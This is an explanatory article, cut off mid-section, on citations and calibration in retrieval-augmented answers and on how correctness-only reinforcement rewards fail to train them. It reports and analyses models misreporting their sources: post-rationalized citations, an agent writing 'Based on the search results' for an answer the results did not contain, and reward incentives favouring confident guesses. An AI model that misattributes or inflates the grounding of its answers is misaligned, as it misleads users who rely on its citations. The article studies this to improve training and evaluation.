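# Citing sources and stating confidence in retrieval-augmented answers: why training for correct answers is not enough

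## What a sourced and qualified answer has to get right

Retrieval-augmented generation is a method for answering questions with a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. A search step first fetches documents relevant to the question, and the model then writes its answer with them as part of its input. Without them, the model has only the knowledge stored in its parameters during training, which goes out of date and includes no record of where a fact came from. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which named the method, calls this stored knowledge parametric memory. Documents make up for some of its faults, since people can read and update a document collection.

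A system can answer correctly and still fail to give readers two things they need to rely on the answer: a pointer to the document that supports each statement, and some indication of how likely the statement is to be true.

### From a question to a cited answer

The simplest version retrieves passages once, then writes the answer. A retriever compares the question with every passage (a short piece of text) in a collection and returns the closest few. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, turned each passage and the question into vectors, and in training took the five or ten passages whose vectors best matched the question's. Later systems number the passages, paste them into the model's prompt along with the question, and instruct the model to put a bracketed passage number after each statement in its answer.

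Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, define the task formally. Given a question $x$ and a collection $\mathcal{D}$, the model produces sentences $s_1, \dots, s_N$, and for each sentence $s_i$ a set of cited passages $\mathcal{C}_i \subseteq \mathcal{D}$. Each sentence counts as one claim that a reader can check. Their opening example is a three-sentence answer from ChatGPT. Two of the sentences have no supporting citation, and the other cites an irrelevant passage. The answer also misses the number the question asked for, 451,225, which was in two of the retrieved passages.

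In an invented example, someone asks when a certain bridge opened, and the retriever returns three passages. Passage 1, from the city archive, has the correct year, 1931. Passage 2, from a travel blog, has 1932. Passage 3 is about a different bridge.

A search agent replaces the single retrieval step with a loop. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instructs the model to reason first and then write either a search query or a final answer, each between its own pair of markers. If the model writes a query, the software runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues. If it writes neither, the software inserts a prompt to rethink. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches its limit on actions. On the bridge question, an agent could find the two dates and search again for a report of the opening ceremony. It would still return only "1931",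 because the Search-R1 prompt specifies an answer "without detailed illustrations" and does not require a source.

### Four properties that come apart

Four answers to the bridge question all give 1931. The full answer reads "1931, about 90 percent likely; a travel blog has 1932" and cites passage 1. The uncited answer gives only the year. The miscited answer cites passage 3 for the year. The one-sided answer cites passage 1, adds "without doubt", and leaves out the blog.

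Answer correctness means that the answer matches the reference answer or the facts. All four answers meet this standard. But a correct answer is weak evidence that the model used the retrieved documents. On Natural Questions, a standard question-answering dataset, Lewis and colleagues' model correctly answered 11.8 percent of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer, presumably from parametric memory or indirect clues.

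Citation support means that the cited passage backs the claim. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual definition and calls the property "attributable to identified sources". A passage $P$ supports a claim $s$ if an ordinary reader would affirm the sentence "According to $P$, $s$". The claim has to be complete enough to stand alone, because nobody can test "he was 25 years old" without knowing who and when. Some inference is allowed, so a passage with George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album supports the claim that he was 25 when it came out, although the reader has to do the subtraction. The claim that the bridge opened in 1931 passes the test with the city archive as $P$ but fails with passage 3.

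Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave truth and source quality to other measures, so an answer of "1932" that cites the travel blog counts as fully supported even though it is wrong. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) report the same problem with TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Their model could find real quotes supporting false claims.

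The one-sided answer also passes the support test, since the archive does back 1931 and the test doesn't check what an answer omits. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) warned in *WebGPT* that their training procedure encouraged such answers by rewarding references that human labelers would find convincing, whether or not they were a fair sample of the evidence. They also noted that citations make answers look more authoritative, which could lead people to rely too heavily on those answers.

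Citation faithfulness means that the model relied on the passage it cites when it wrote the claim. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation $(s, a_j)$ faithful if the document $a_j$ was retrieved, supports the claim $s$, and causally affected $s$. The causal condition is new, and nobody can check it by reading the answer. Two runs of a model could produce the full answer word for word, even if one took the year from passage 1 and the other took it from parametric memory and then attached a passage that seemed to fit. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalization, and in their experiments they found it in up to 57 percent of citations.

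For the bridge, it hardly matters whether the model relied on the cited passage, as long as the passage supports the claim, because anyone can check the archive entry. Wallat and colleagues are concerned with legal and medical questions, where the documents are hard to read and a user may trust the citation instead of checking it. That concern seems right, but it means faithfulness matters most where support is hard to check. Menick and colleagues trained their own system for agreement between answer and quote. They did not try to guarantee that the quote was the reason for the answer, and treated that as separate work.

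Many papers use "faithfulness" to mean citation support, which is a misleading use of the word. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tests a small, four-billion-parameter model that searches research papers and writes text with citations. The model's best faithfulness score is about 0.58, so about 42 percent of its cited claims lacked support in the source they named. An automatic classifier computed the score by comparing each claim with its cited source, so the score doesn't measure what the model relied on. The result comes from one model, run with one random seed on one collection.

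Systems that pass text through several models have more places to lose a citation. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) labels each sentence by comparing it with the earlier sentences it draws on, and distinguishes unsupported sentences from supported ones with bad citations. It labels a sentence "uncited output" if the earlier sentences had citations and the new one has none. The uncited bridge answer would get that label if an earlier note had read "1931, city archive" and the final writing step dropped the source.

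Calibration, finally, is agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Writing $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction, $Y$ for the truth and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, perfect calibration means

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

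Calibration is a property of many answers taken together. For a single answer, we can only judge whether the stated confidence fits the evidence. If the archive is right nine times in ten when a city archive and a travel blog differ by a year, then "about 90 percent" fits the bridge question and "without doubt" is too strong.

| Answer | Correct | Cited passage supports it | Model relied on that passage | Confidence fits the evidence |
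|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | yes | yes | cannot tell from the text | yes |
| Uncited | yes | no citation | no citation | none stated |
| Miscited | yes | no | cannot tell from the text | none stated |
| One-sided | yes | yes | cannot tell from the text | no |

### Putting a number on calibration

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin. With $n$ answers in $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

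$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $q_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(q_i - o_i)^2.$$

Lower is better for both. Suppose a model answers the bridge question and four others like it.

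| Question | Stated confidence | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our bridge | 0.9 | right (1) | 0.01 |
| Bridge B | 0.9 | right (1) | 0.01 |
| Bridge C | 0.9 | wrong (0) | 0.81 |
| Bridge D | 0.6 | right (1) | 0.16 |
| Bridge E | 0.6 | wrong (0) | 0.36 |

The squared differences add up to 1.35, so the Brier score is 1.35 / 5 = 0.27. For ECE, the three answers at 0.9 share a bin with accuracy 0.667 and a gap of 0.233, and the two answers at 0.6 share one with accuracy 0.5 and a gap of 0.1. Weighting the gaps by bin size gives 0.6 × 0.233 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.18. (Five answers are far too few for a real estimate.)

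ECE and the Brier score can disagree about which model is better. Suppose a model gives the same five answers, three of them right, and puts 0.6 on each. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence is useless for spotting the two errors. A second model puts 0.9 on the three right answers and 0.1 on the two wrong ones. Its ECE is worse, at 0.1, although a reader would learn far more from its confidence. The Brier score, where lower is also better, correctly favors the second model, at 0.01 against 0.24 for the first.

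The Brier score has another useful feature. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $q = p$. Stating the true probability is the best policy, so the score can serve as a training signal as well as a measurement, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds it to a reward for correct answers.

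### Rewards, rollouts and groups

A reward is a number that scores a model's output. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. A rollout is one complete attempt at a question. For a search agent, it includes the reasoning, the queries, the retrieved results and the final answer. Jin and colleagues exclude the retrieved text from the adjustment, so training acts only on the words the model wrote.

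The number can come from people, from a second model that has learned to predict people's preferences, or from a program. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, RLVR for short, for training in which a program checks the output:

$$v(x, y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if the answer in } y \text{ is correct,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

It used this reward, with $\alpha = 10$, on about 30,000 prompts consisting of mathematics problems and instructions that a program can verify. Training also included a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. With $\alpha = 1$, the reward is the plain correctness reward, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

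Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a common way to turn such rewards into parameter updates. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, PPO, trains an additional model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that model, samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same question, and scores each against the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

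The result is called the advantage. Training makes a rollout more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. In the basic version, every token (word or piece of a word) in a rollout receives the same advantage, including the tokens of a citation.

Suppose a group contains the four bridge answers and a fifth that gives 1932, and the checker looks only at the year. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. Each answer with the right year gets an advantage of 0.5, including the miscited one, and the wrong answer gets −2. Without the wrong answer, all the rewards are 1, every numerator is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) points out for questions that are too easy or too hard. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Correct answers get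 a larger advantage when they are rarer. If only one answer in five is right, its advantage is 2.

### From human raters to answer checkers

Early developers paid more attention to evidence than some of their successors did. The 2020 system of Lewis and colleagues returned plain text with no citations. WebGPT, from late 2021, was a version of GPT-3 that could search the web, follow links and quote extracts, which became numbered references for its answer. Rashkin and colleagues published their definition of attribution in the same month. GopherCite, the 280-billion-parameter system of Menick and colleagues, followed in March 2022 and gave verbatim quotes from its sources. Human raters found its answers plausible and supported 80 percent of the time on a subset of Natural Questions. That rose to 90 percent when the system declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was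 lowest.

WebGPT and GopherCite were both trained on data from people who could see the evidence. WebGPT's labelers were told that answers should be backed by trustworthy references, and GopherCite's raters judged whether each quote was enough to establish the answer.

The search agents of 2025 were trained on rewards computed by a program. *ReSearch* (2025) used GRPO to train a model to search without worked examples of reasoning to imitate. Jin and colleagues rewarded the model only when its final answer exactly matched the reference. On seven question-answering datasets, they reported average relative gains over other retrieval methods of 41 percent for a seven-billion-parameter model and 20 percent for a three-billion-parameter model. Because an exact match can be computed without anyone reading a passage, the reward is practical to apply to every rollout, but it is also the same whichever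 passage the answer came from.

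## What a correctness reward pays for and what it ignores

The exact-match reward that Jin and colleagues gave their search agent fits in one line. For a question $x$ and a rollout $y$,

$$r(x, y) = \text{EM}(a_{\text{pred}}, a_{\text{gold}}).$$

Here $a_{\text{pred}}$ is the text between the model's answer markers, $a_{\text{gold}}$ is the reference answer, and EM is 1 if the two strings match and 0 otherwise. Jin and colleagues left out a formatting reward because their model already followed the format. They also decided against using a second neural network to score answers, partly because it would take more compute and partly because large-scale reinforcement learning is sensitive to the form of the reward.

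### Citations and confidence leave the score unchanged

Divide the final text of a rollout into an answer $a$, its citations $c$ and its stated confidence $q$. If $a$ has probability $p$ of matching the reference, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid a, c, q] = p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 0 = p,$$

whatever $c$ and $q$ are. Suppose each of the four bridge answers has "1931" between the answer markers and everything else outside them. All four then score 1. Citing a passage about the wrong bridge costs nothing, and neither does replacing "about 90 percent likely" with "without doubt".

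The placement matters because exact match fails if there is anything extra between the markers. A model that wrote "1931 [1]" there instead of "1931" would score 0. *ReSearch* uses a softer score, F1, which combines the share of the model's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer. If the full answer went into the scored field, only one of its nine or ten words would match, and its F1 would be about 0.2. The other part of the *ReSearch* reward checks that the markers are in order and that the answer is in a box. With either reward, a developer who wants citations has to keep them out of the scored field, and outside that field they have no effect on the score.

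### Guessing scores higher than abstaining

A correctness reward gives 0 to both a wrong answer and an honest "I don't know", so a guess never scores lower than an abstention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response under a binary grader, meaning one that scores every response 0 or 1, gives at least one response a 1, and gives every abstention a 0. Their proof is that, however uncertain the model is about the right answer, at least one response has some chance of scoring 1, while an abstention has none.

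Suppose the retriever returns only passage 3, which is about the other bridge, and the model can tell only that ours opened in the 1930s. If the ten years are equally likely, answering "1931" has an expected score of 0.1, and abstaining scores 0.

The effect on training is easy to work out with GRPO. Say seven of eight rollouts abstain and the eighth guesses 1931. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the lucky guess gets an advantage of 2.65 and each abstention gets −0.38. If the guess is wrong, all eight rewards are 0 and the group has no effect. An abstention can never get a positive advantage, because its reward is the lowest possible and can't exceed the group's mean. (If all eight rollouts abstain, the rewards also tie, so a model that already abstains reliably on some kind of question could go on doing so. Training wears abstention away where the model sometimes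 guesses and is sometimes right.)

Retrieval makes the problem rarer because it raises $p$ on many questions, but Kalai and colleagues point out that their proof also covers models with search. Binary grading still favors a guess whenever the search fails to find the answer. They focus mainly on benchmarks, and nine of the ten popular ones they examined used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". Correctness training uses the same grading as its reward, so the argument applies there too.

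Their remedy is to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer and to state the threshold $t$ in the question's instructions. Answering then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above 0 exactly when $p > t$. At $t = 0.5$ a wrong answer costs 1 point, at 0.75 it costs 3, and at 0.9 it costs 9. (The paper gives 2 for the middle value, apparently a slip.) With $t = 0.75$, the guess with a 10 percent chance has an expected score of −2.6 and the model does better to abstain. An answer with a 90 percent chance still has an expected score of 0.6.

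The penalty makes abstaining worthwhile, but an answer given at 76 percent confidence still scores the same as one given at 99 percent. *Beyond Binary Rewards* criticizes the plain correctness reward for the same flaw and reports that training on it worsened models' calibration on unfamiliar datasets.

### How much credit goes to finding evidence

Besides writing the final text, a search agent has to find its evidence. In *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) work out how much a reward for right answers encourages this.

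Consider a group of $n$ rollouts for one question. Let $C_i = 1$ if rollout $i$ gives the right answer, and let $H_i = 1$ if any of its search results contained that answer. Let $p_H$ be the share of rollouts with $H_i = 1$, and suppose $0 < p_H < 1$. Let $P_1$ be the accuracy of the rollouts that found evidence ($H_i = 1$) and $P_0$ the accuracy of the rest. The grounding gap is $\Delta = P_1 - P_0$.

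With a correctness reward, the advantage of rollout $i$ is $(C_i - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Summing over the $n p_H$ rollouts that found evidence gives

$$\sum_{i:\,H_i=1} \hat{A}_i = \frac{n p_H}{\sigma}\,(P_1 - \mu).$$

The group mean is $\mu = p_H P_1 + (1-p_H) P_0$, so $P_1 - \mu = (1-p_H)\Delta$, and therefore

$$\sum_{i:\,H_i=1} \hat{A}_i = \frac{n\,p_H(1-p_H)}{\sigma}\,\Delta.$$

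Advantages in a group add up to zero, so the rollouts without evidence get the same total with the opposite sign.

Suppose eight rollouts answer the bridge question. Four of them find the archive entry, and three of those four answer 1931. The credit for finding the entry depends on how well the four that don't find it do.

| Right, with evidence | Right, without evidence | $\Delta$ | $\sigma$ | Total advantage of rollouts with evidence |
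|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | −0.25 | 0.33 | −1.5 |

In the first row, each right answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1, so the advantages of the four rollouts with evidence add up to 3 − 1 = 2. In the second row, the model remembers the date about as often as it reads it correctly, and the total is zero. In the third, the model is right more often from memory than from reading, so on balance training discourages the rollouts that found the archive.

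The gap can close because the model answers well from parametric memory, which raises $P_0$, or because it misreads its passages, which lowers $P_1$. Liu and colleagues give an example of misreading. An agent was asked for the color of the cue ball in pool, and its search results mentioned white cue balls, but it answered "red", which one passage gave as the color of other balls. The whole rollout scored 0, so training made the successful search less likely along with the wrong answer. In a Search-R1 training run that they examined token by token, 38 to 51 percent of the search tokens leading up to a first useful result were in rollouts that ended in a wrong answer.

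The identity adds up one number per rollout, but the actual update also depends on how sensitive each token's probability is to a change in the parameters. The model's search behavior can therefore change even when the sum is zero.

The derivation holds for any yes-or-no property $H$ of a rollout, not just one about evidence. $H$ could be whether the cited passage supports the claim or whether the answer contains the words "without doubt". Under a correctness reward, each such property gets credit in proportion to how much more often rollouts with it are correct.

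### What happened to the evidence in training

To test whether this matters in practice, Liu and colleagues reproduced the Search-R1 recipe with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using GRPO with five rollouts per question. The questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA; those in HotpotQA need facts from more than one document. Each search returned three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They also trained a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that computes its updates over whole sequences.

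They tested both models on 51,713 questions from seven benchmarks. Training raised the smaller model's average exact-match score from 14.0 to 37.4 percent, with gains on all seven. They then measured the share of correct answers that appeared in at least one retrieved passage. The table gives that share, in percent, before and after correctness training.

| Benchmark | 3B, before | 3B, after | 30B, before | 30B, after |
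|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 89.3 | 97.4 | 96.5 | 99.2 |
| TriviaQA | 86.1 | 95.5 | 96.0 | 98.3 |
| PopQA | 88.0 | 97.5 | 98.4 | 99.4 |
| HotpotQA | 76.8 | 79.3 | 90.7 | 92.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 46.7 | 55.1 | 74.5 | 78.4 |
| MuSiQue | 88.3 | 71.8 | 94.8 | 97.7 |
| Bamboogle | 84.0 | 42.9 | 86.2 | 93.2 |
| Reported average | 75.0 | 76.9 | 89.3 | 92.3 |

During training, the smaller model's evidence-supported share fell by half on Bamboogle and from 88.3 to 71.8 percent on MuSiQue. Its searches also turned up the answer less often on both benchmarks. On Bamboogle, they did so for 35.2 percent of questions before training and 19.2 percent after. Accuracy rose nonetheless, so the model was presumably answering more from memory.

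Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so the percentages are based on small counts. Before training, 21 of 25 correct answers were supported, and afterwards 15 of 35 were. That difference is too large to attribute to the choice of questions, but it comes from a single training run, and Liu and colleagues report variation between runs only for their own method.

However, the share rose on five of the seven benchmarks for the smaller model and on all seven for the larger one. The smaller model's reported average rose from 75.0 to 76.9 percent, but a plain average of its seven shares fell from 79.9 to 77.1 percent. The averages differ because Liu and colleagues average the rate of finding evidence and the accuracy given evidence separately across benchmarks, then multiply the results. On this evidence, correctness training can make an agent rely less on what it finds, but it doesn't do so in general.

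"Supported" is also a weak term here, because it means only that the reference answer appeared as a string of characters in some passage the agent retrieved. If passage 3 said that the other bridge closed for repairs in 1931, it would count as support for our bridge's opening date. Short answers make such false matches more likely, and about 16 percent of the reference answers in the training data have four characters or fewer. The test can also miss real evidence on yes-or-no questions, because the passage rarely contains the word "yes". Liu and colleagues checked how often the test misses real evidence, using HotpotQA's annotated documents, and found that it missed 3.6 percent, nearly all of them yes-or-no questions. They didn't measure how often it accepts irrelevant passages.

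The measure also doesn't cover citations, which these agents do not write, or whether the model relied on the passage. In one of the paper's sample rollouts, someone asks which way the earth orbits the sun. The agent searches and gets passages on the length and shape of the orbit, but none gives the direction. It then writes "Based on the search results", followed by the correct answer, counterclockwise. The answer gets a reward of 1, even though that phrase would lead a reader to believe, wrongly, that the answer came from the search results.

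### Moving credit toward the search

Liu and colleagues propose a correction called Grounded Credit Assignment. It keeps the correctness reward and changes the advantage of individual tokens, by at most 10 percent. For token $t$ of rollout $i$,

$$A_{i,t} = \hat{A}_i + 0.2\,|\hat{A}_i|\,w\,c_t.$$

The weight $w$ depends on how the rollout went and on what the token was for. Searches count as useful up to and including the first one that returns the answer, and as redundant after that. The factor $c_t$, which is between 0 and 0.5, concentrates the change on tokens the model was unsure about when $w$ is positive, and on tokens it was confident about when $w$ is negative.

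| Rollout | Useful search | Redundant or failed search | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found evidence, right | +0.5 | −0.1 | +1.0 |
| Found evidence, wrong | +0.5 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Found evidence, ran out of turns | +0.5 | −0.1 | 0 |
| No evidence, right, though the collection has the answer | none | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| No evidence, wrong | none | 0 | 0 |

If the collection doesn't contain the answer, a correct answer from memory is legitimate, and the method excludes that rollout from the update.

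In the first group of eight, every advantage was 1 or −1. One rollout found the archive entry but still answered wrongly. With $c_t$ at its maximum, the advantage for its useful search tokens rises from −1 to −0.95, and the advantage for its answer tokens falls from −1 to −1.1. The rollout that answered correctly without evidence keeps 99 percent of the credit for its answer.

These changes are tiny, but the ones for useful searches all go in the same direction, so they don't cancel. In the second group, where the advantages of the rollouts with evidence summed to 0, the correction adds as much as 0.05 times the size of each rollout's advantage to its useful search tokens. With one such token per rollout, the total is 0.17, and it stays positive however small the grounding gap becomes.

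With the correction, the 3B model's average exact-match score rose from 37.4 to 43.1 percent, and its evidence-supported share rose from 76.9 to 93.4 percent, reaching 96.0 percent on Bamboogle and 98.4 percent on MuSiQue. Most of the improvement came from finding the answer more often. The agent's searches found it for 64.7 percent of questions, up from 45.8 percent, while accuracy on questions where the agent had found the answer stayed at about 66 percent. The 30B model gained 6.3 points of exact match, but its evidence-supported share was already 92.3 percent and rose only to 94.1 percent.

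Liu and colleagues also tested which parts of the method matter. Treating useful and redundant searches alike lowered the smaller model's share to 82.0 percent. Because the corrected runs had used a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, the researchers gave plain Search-R1 the same penalty, and it did slightly worse than before. When they raised the limit on corrections to 50 percent of the advantage, the gain in exact match almost disappeared, and a run with no effective limit collapsed.

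The 93.4 percent figure needs some caution. The correction and the measurement use the same string match, so some of the increase could come from passages that merely contain the right string. The gain in exact match is harder to explain that way, and a separate experiment with a stricter test points in the same direction. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, built 14,000 training questions with the supporting passages marked, and gave a four-billion-parameter model extra credit for retrieving them. Average F1 over the seven benchmarks was 51.3 percent with a reward for the answer alone, 52.6 percent with the credit added to the reward for the whole rollout, and 54.3 percent with the credit given to the specific search that found the passage. On separate test questions with marked passages, this last model retrieved more of the evidence than the one rewarded for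 answers alone.

Both methods need a reference answer or marked passages for every training question. Neither rewards a citation.

### Do better answers bring better sourcing?

One argument for the plain correctness reward is that it will improve sourcing by itself, because an agent has to find good evidence to answer hard questions. The 30B model's results fit this view, as do the smaller model's results on five of the seven benchmarks.

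According to the grounding-gap identity, a correctness reward favors searching for evidence only when finding it makes a right answer much more likely. For that, the model must be unable to answer easily from memory and must read its passages well. Questions about recent events or a company's internal documents should qualify, but questions about famous facts should not. The rollouts in a group also have to differ, because the reward does nothing to favor the search if all of them find the evidence or all of them answer correctly. Larger models remember more, which weakens the incentive to search, but they also read better, which strengthens it. The identity alone doesn't determine which effect will be larger.

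Even under good conditions, the argument applies only to retrieval. Two rollouts that both find the archive entry and answer 1931 get the same advantage, even if one cites the entry and the other cites nothing. Across a whole group, supported citations can get some credit indirectly, because a rollout that never found the archive can't cite it and is also more likely to be wrong. But adding a citation after the answer can't make the answer right. If a model had to quote its evidence first, it might answer better, and a correctness reward would then favor quoting. That seems plausible for questions that take careful reading.

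Indirect credit for expressing confidence may well push the model toward overconfidence. Suppose four of eight rollouts say "without doubt" and three of them are right, while the other four hedge and two of them are right. The group's mean reward is 0.625 and its standard deviation is 0.48, so the confident rollouts have a total advantage of 8 × 0.25 × 0.25 / 0.48, or about 1. Training therefore makes "without doubt" more probable, although a quarter of the answers that used it were wrong. The reward penalizes a confident wrong answer no more than any other wrong answer.

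### What raters reward

Many developers also train on human preferences, often through a reward model that learns from raters' choices between two responses. Unlike an exact-match checker, a person can open the cited page. The raters for WebGPT and GopherCite were instructed to consider the evidence, but ordinary users are not, and their votes give little reason to think they do.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes from people who had asked a question and seen answers from two anonymous search-equipped models. They analyzed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for paired comparisons, extended with features of the responses:

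$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = s_A - s_B + \sum_k \beta_k\,(x_{A,k} - x_{B,k}).$$

Here $s$ is the overall strength of the model that wrote a response, $x_k$ is a feature such as length, and $\beta_k$ is the weight that voters seem to give it. The weight was 0.33 for length and 0.21 for the number of citations, so longer answers and answers with more citations tended to win.

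For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues also had a language model compare each claim with the page it cited. In predicting votes, citations that supported the claim had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones had a weight of 0.27. One more normalized unit of either multiplies a response's odds of winning by about 1.3. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. A model trained on these votes would gain almost as much from adding an irrelevant citation as from adding a supporting one.

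These are correlations in a fairly small sample. Longer answers make more claims and so tend to have more citations of both kinds, which may partly explain both weights. Still, nothing in the votes suggests that users were checking the citations.

Experts seem more discriminating. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analyzed 12,249 comparisons in which 102 researchers judged answers to scientific questions, and another 169 by annotators who had PhDs or were working toward them. In both sets, the experts preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources but had fewer citations. The effects in the larger set were small. Increasing the range of sources by one standard deviation raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, and increasing the number of citations by one standard deviation lowered it by 3.5 points.

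In the smaller set, Hou and colleagues could also count mismatches, such as a citation number with no entry in the reference list. An increase of one standard deviation in these mismatches lowered the chance of winning by 10.1 points. Penalizing them is sensible, but spotting them takes only a glance at the list. The analysis didn't test whether experts notice when a real source fails to support the claim, which is the more important question for training.

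Developers often replace human raters with judge models to save money. Hou and colleagues gave four such models the same comparisons, without access to the sources. Like the experts, the judges favored a wide range of citations, but they did not penalize mismatches to a comparable degree. The researchers then damaged the reference list of one answer in each pair. Scrambling the words in the titles or changing the years lowered the judges' preference for that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the web addresses, so that each title had the wrong link, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, although readers who followed the links would consider this the most serious fault. Judges like these mostly reward a reference list for looking right. Hou and colleagues recommend giving judge models tools to open the sources.

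Preference data can target citations more directly. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) has people label 6,000 sentences by whether they need a citation, then uses the labels to train models with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs without a separate reward model. This teaches a model where readers want a source, but not how to choose one that supports the sentence.

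Evidence on confident wording is thinner. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and that reward models inherit this bias, but it relies on earlier work for this. That preference is consistent with the Search Arena votes, which generally favored longer answers. Neither Miroyan and colleagues nor Hou and colleagues measured how confident the answers sounded, so their data can't show how much adding a well-founded "about 90 percent likely" would hurt the full answer's chances in a vote against the one-sided one.

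## Checking that the cited passage supports the claim

Correctness rewards and preference votes don't reliably measure whether citations support their claims, so a developer has to check this directly. The developer splits the answer into claims, decides which need a citation, fetches the cited text, judges whether it supports the claim, and turns the judgments into a score.

### Citation recall and citation precision

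The usual scores come from ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. ALCE treats each sentence as one claim and allows it up to three citations. A function $\phi(P, s)$ returns 1 if the text $P$ supports the sentence $s$, and 0 otherwise. For a sentence $s_i$ with cited passages $\mathcal{C}_i$,

$$\text{recall}(s_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathcal{C}_i \neq \emptyset \text{ and } \phi(\mathcal{C}_i, s_i) = 1, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

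where $\phi$ reads all the cited passages joined together. Citation recall for the answer is the average over its sentences.

Citation precision is the share of citations that count. A citation $c$ counts if its sentence has a recall of 1 and $c$ is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant if it can't support the sentence alone and the other citations don't need it:

$$\phi(c, s_i) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(\mathcal{C}_i \setminus \{c\}, s_i) = 1.$$

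Suppose the bridge question gets a longer answer. Passage 1 is still the city archive, which gives the year 1931. Passage 2, the travel blog, also mentions that construction took four years. Passage 3 gives 1937 as the opening year of the other bridge, which carries a railway. A new passage, passage 4, is a newspaper report on our bridge's opening ceremony in 1931.

| Sentence | Cites passages | Recall | Citations that count |
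|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931. | 1, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 and 4 |
| It opened six years before the railway bridge. | 1, 3 | 1 | 1 and 3 |
| It took four years to build and cost twice the estimate. | 2 | 0 | none |
| It replaced a ferry. | none | 0 | none |

Citation recall is 2/4 = 0.5, and citation precision is 4/6 = 0.67.

In the first sentence, passage 4 is redundant because the archive alone would be enough, but citing it doesn't lower the score. Gao and colleagues deliberately chose not to penalize redundant citations, because people often cite extra sources to add credibility, and readers may welcome them for something like medical advice. Citing passage 3 does lower the score for the first sentence, because it adds no support. In the second sentence, passage 3 counts as support because the comparison needs both dates. The third sentence is only half right, so it gets no credit.

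A system can easily get high citation scores by copying. When Gao and colleagues returned the top retrieved passage as the answer and cited that same passage, the citation scores were almost perfect. The answers scored badly on fluency because they were unnaturally long. Returning only the first two sentences of the passage fixed the length but left out much of what the question asked for. Evaluations therefore need to measure answer correctness as well as citation quality.

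### How the setup changes the score

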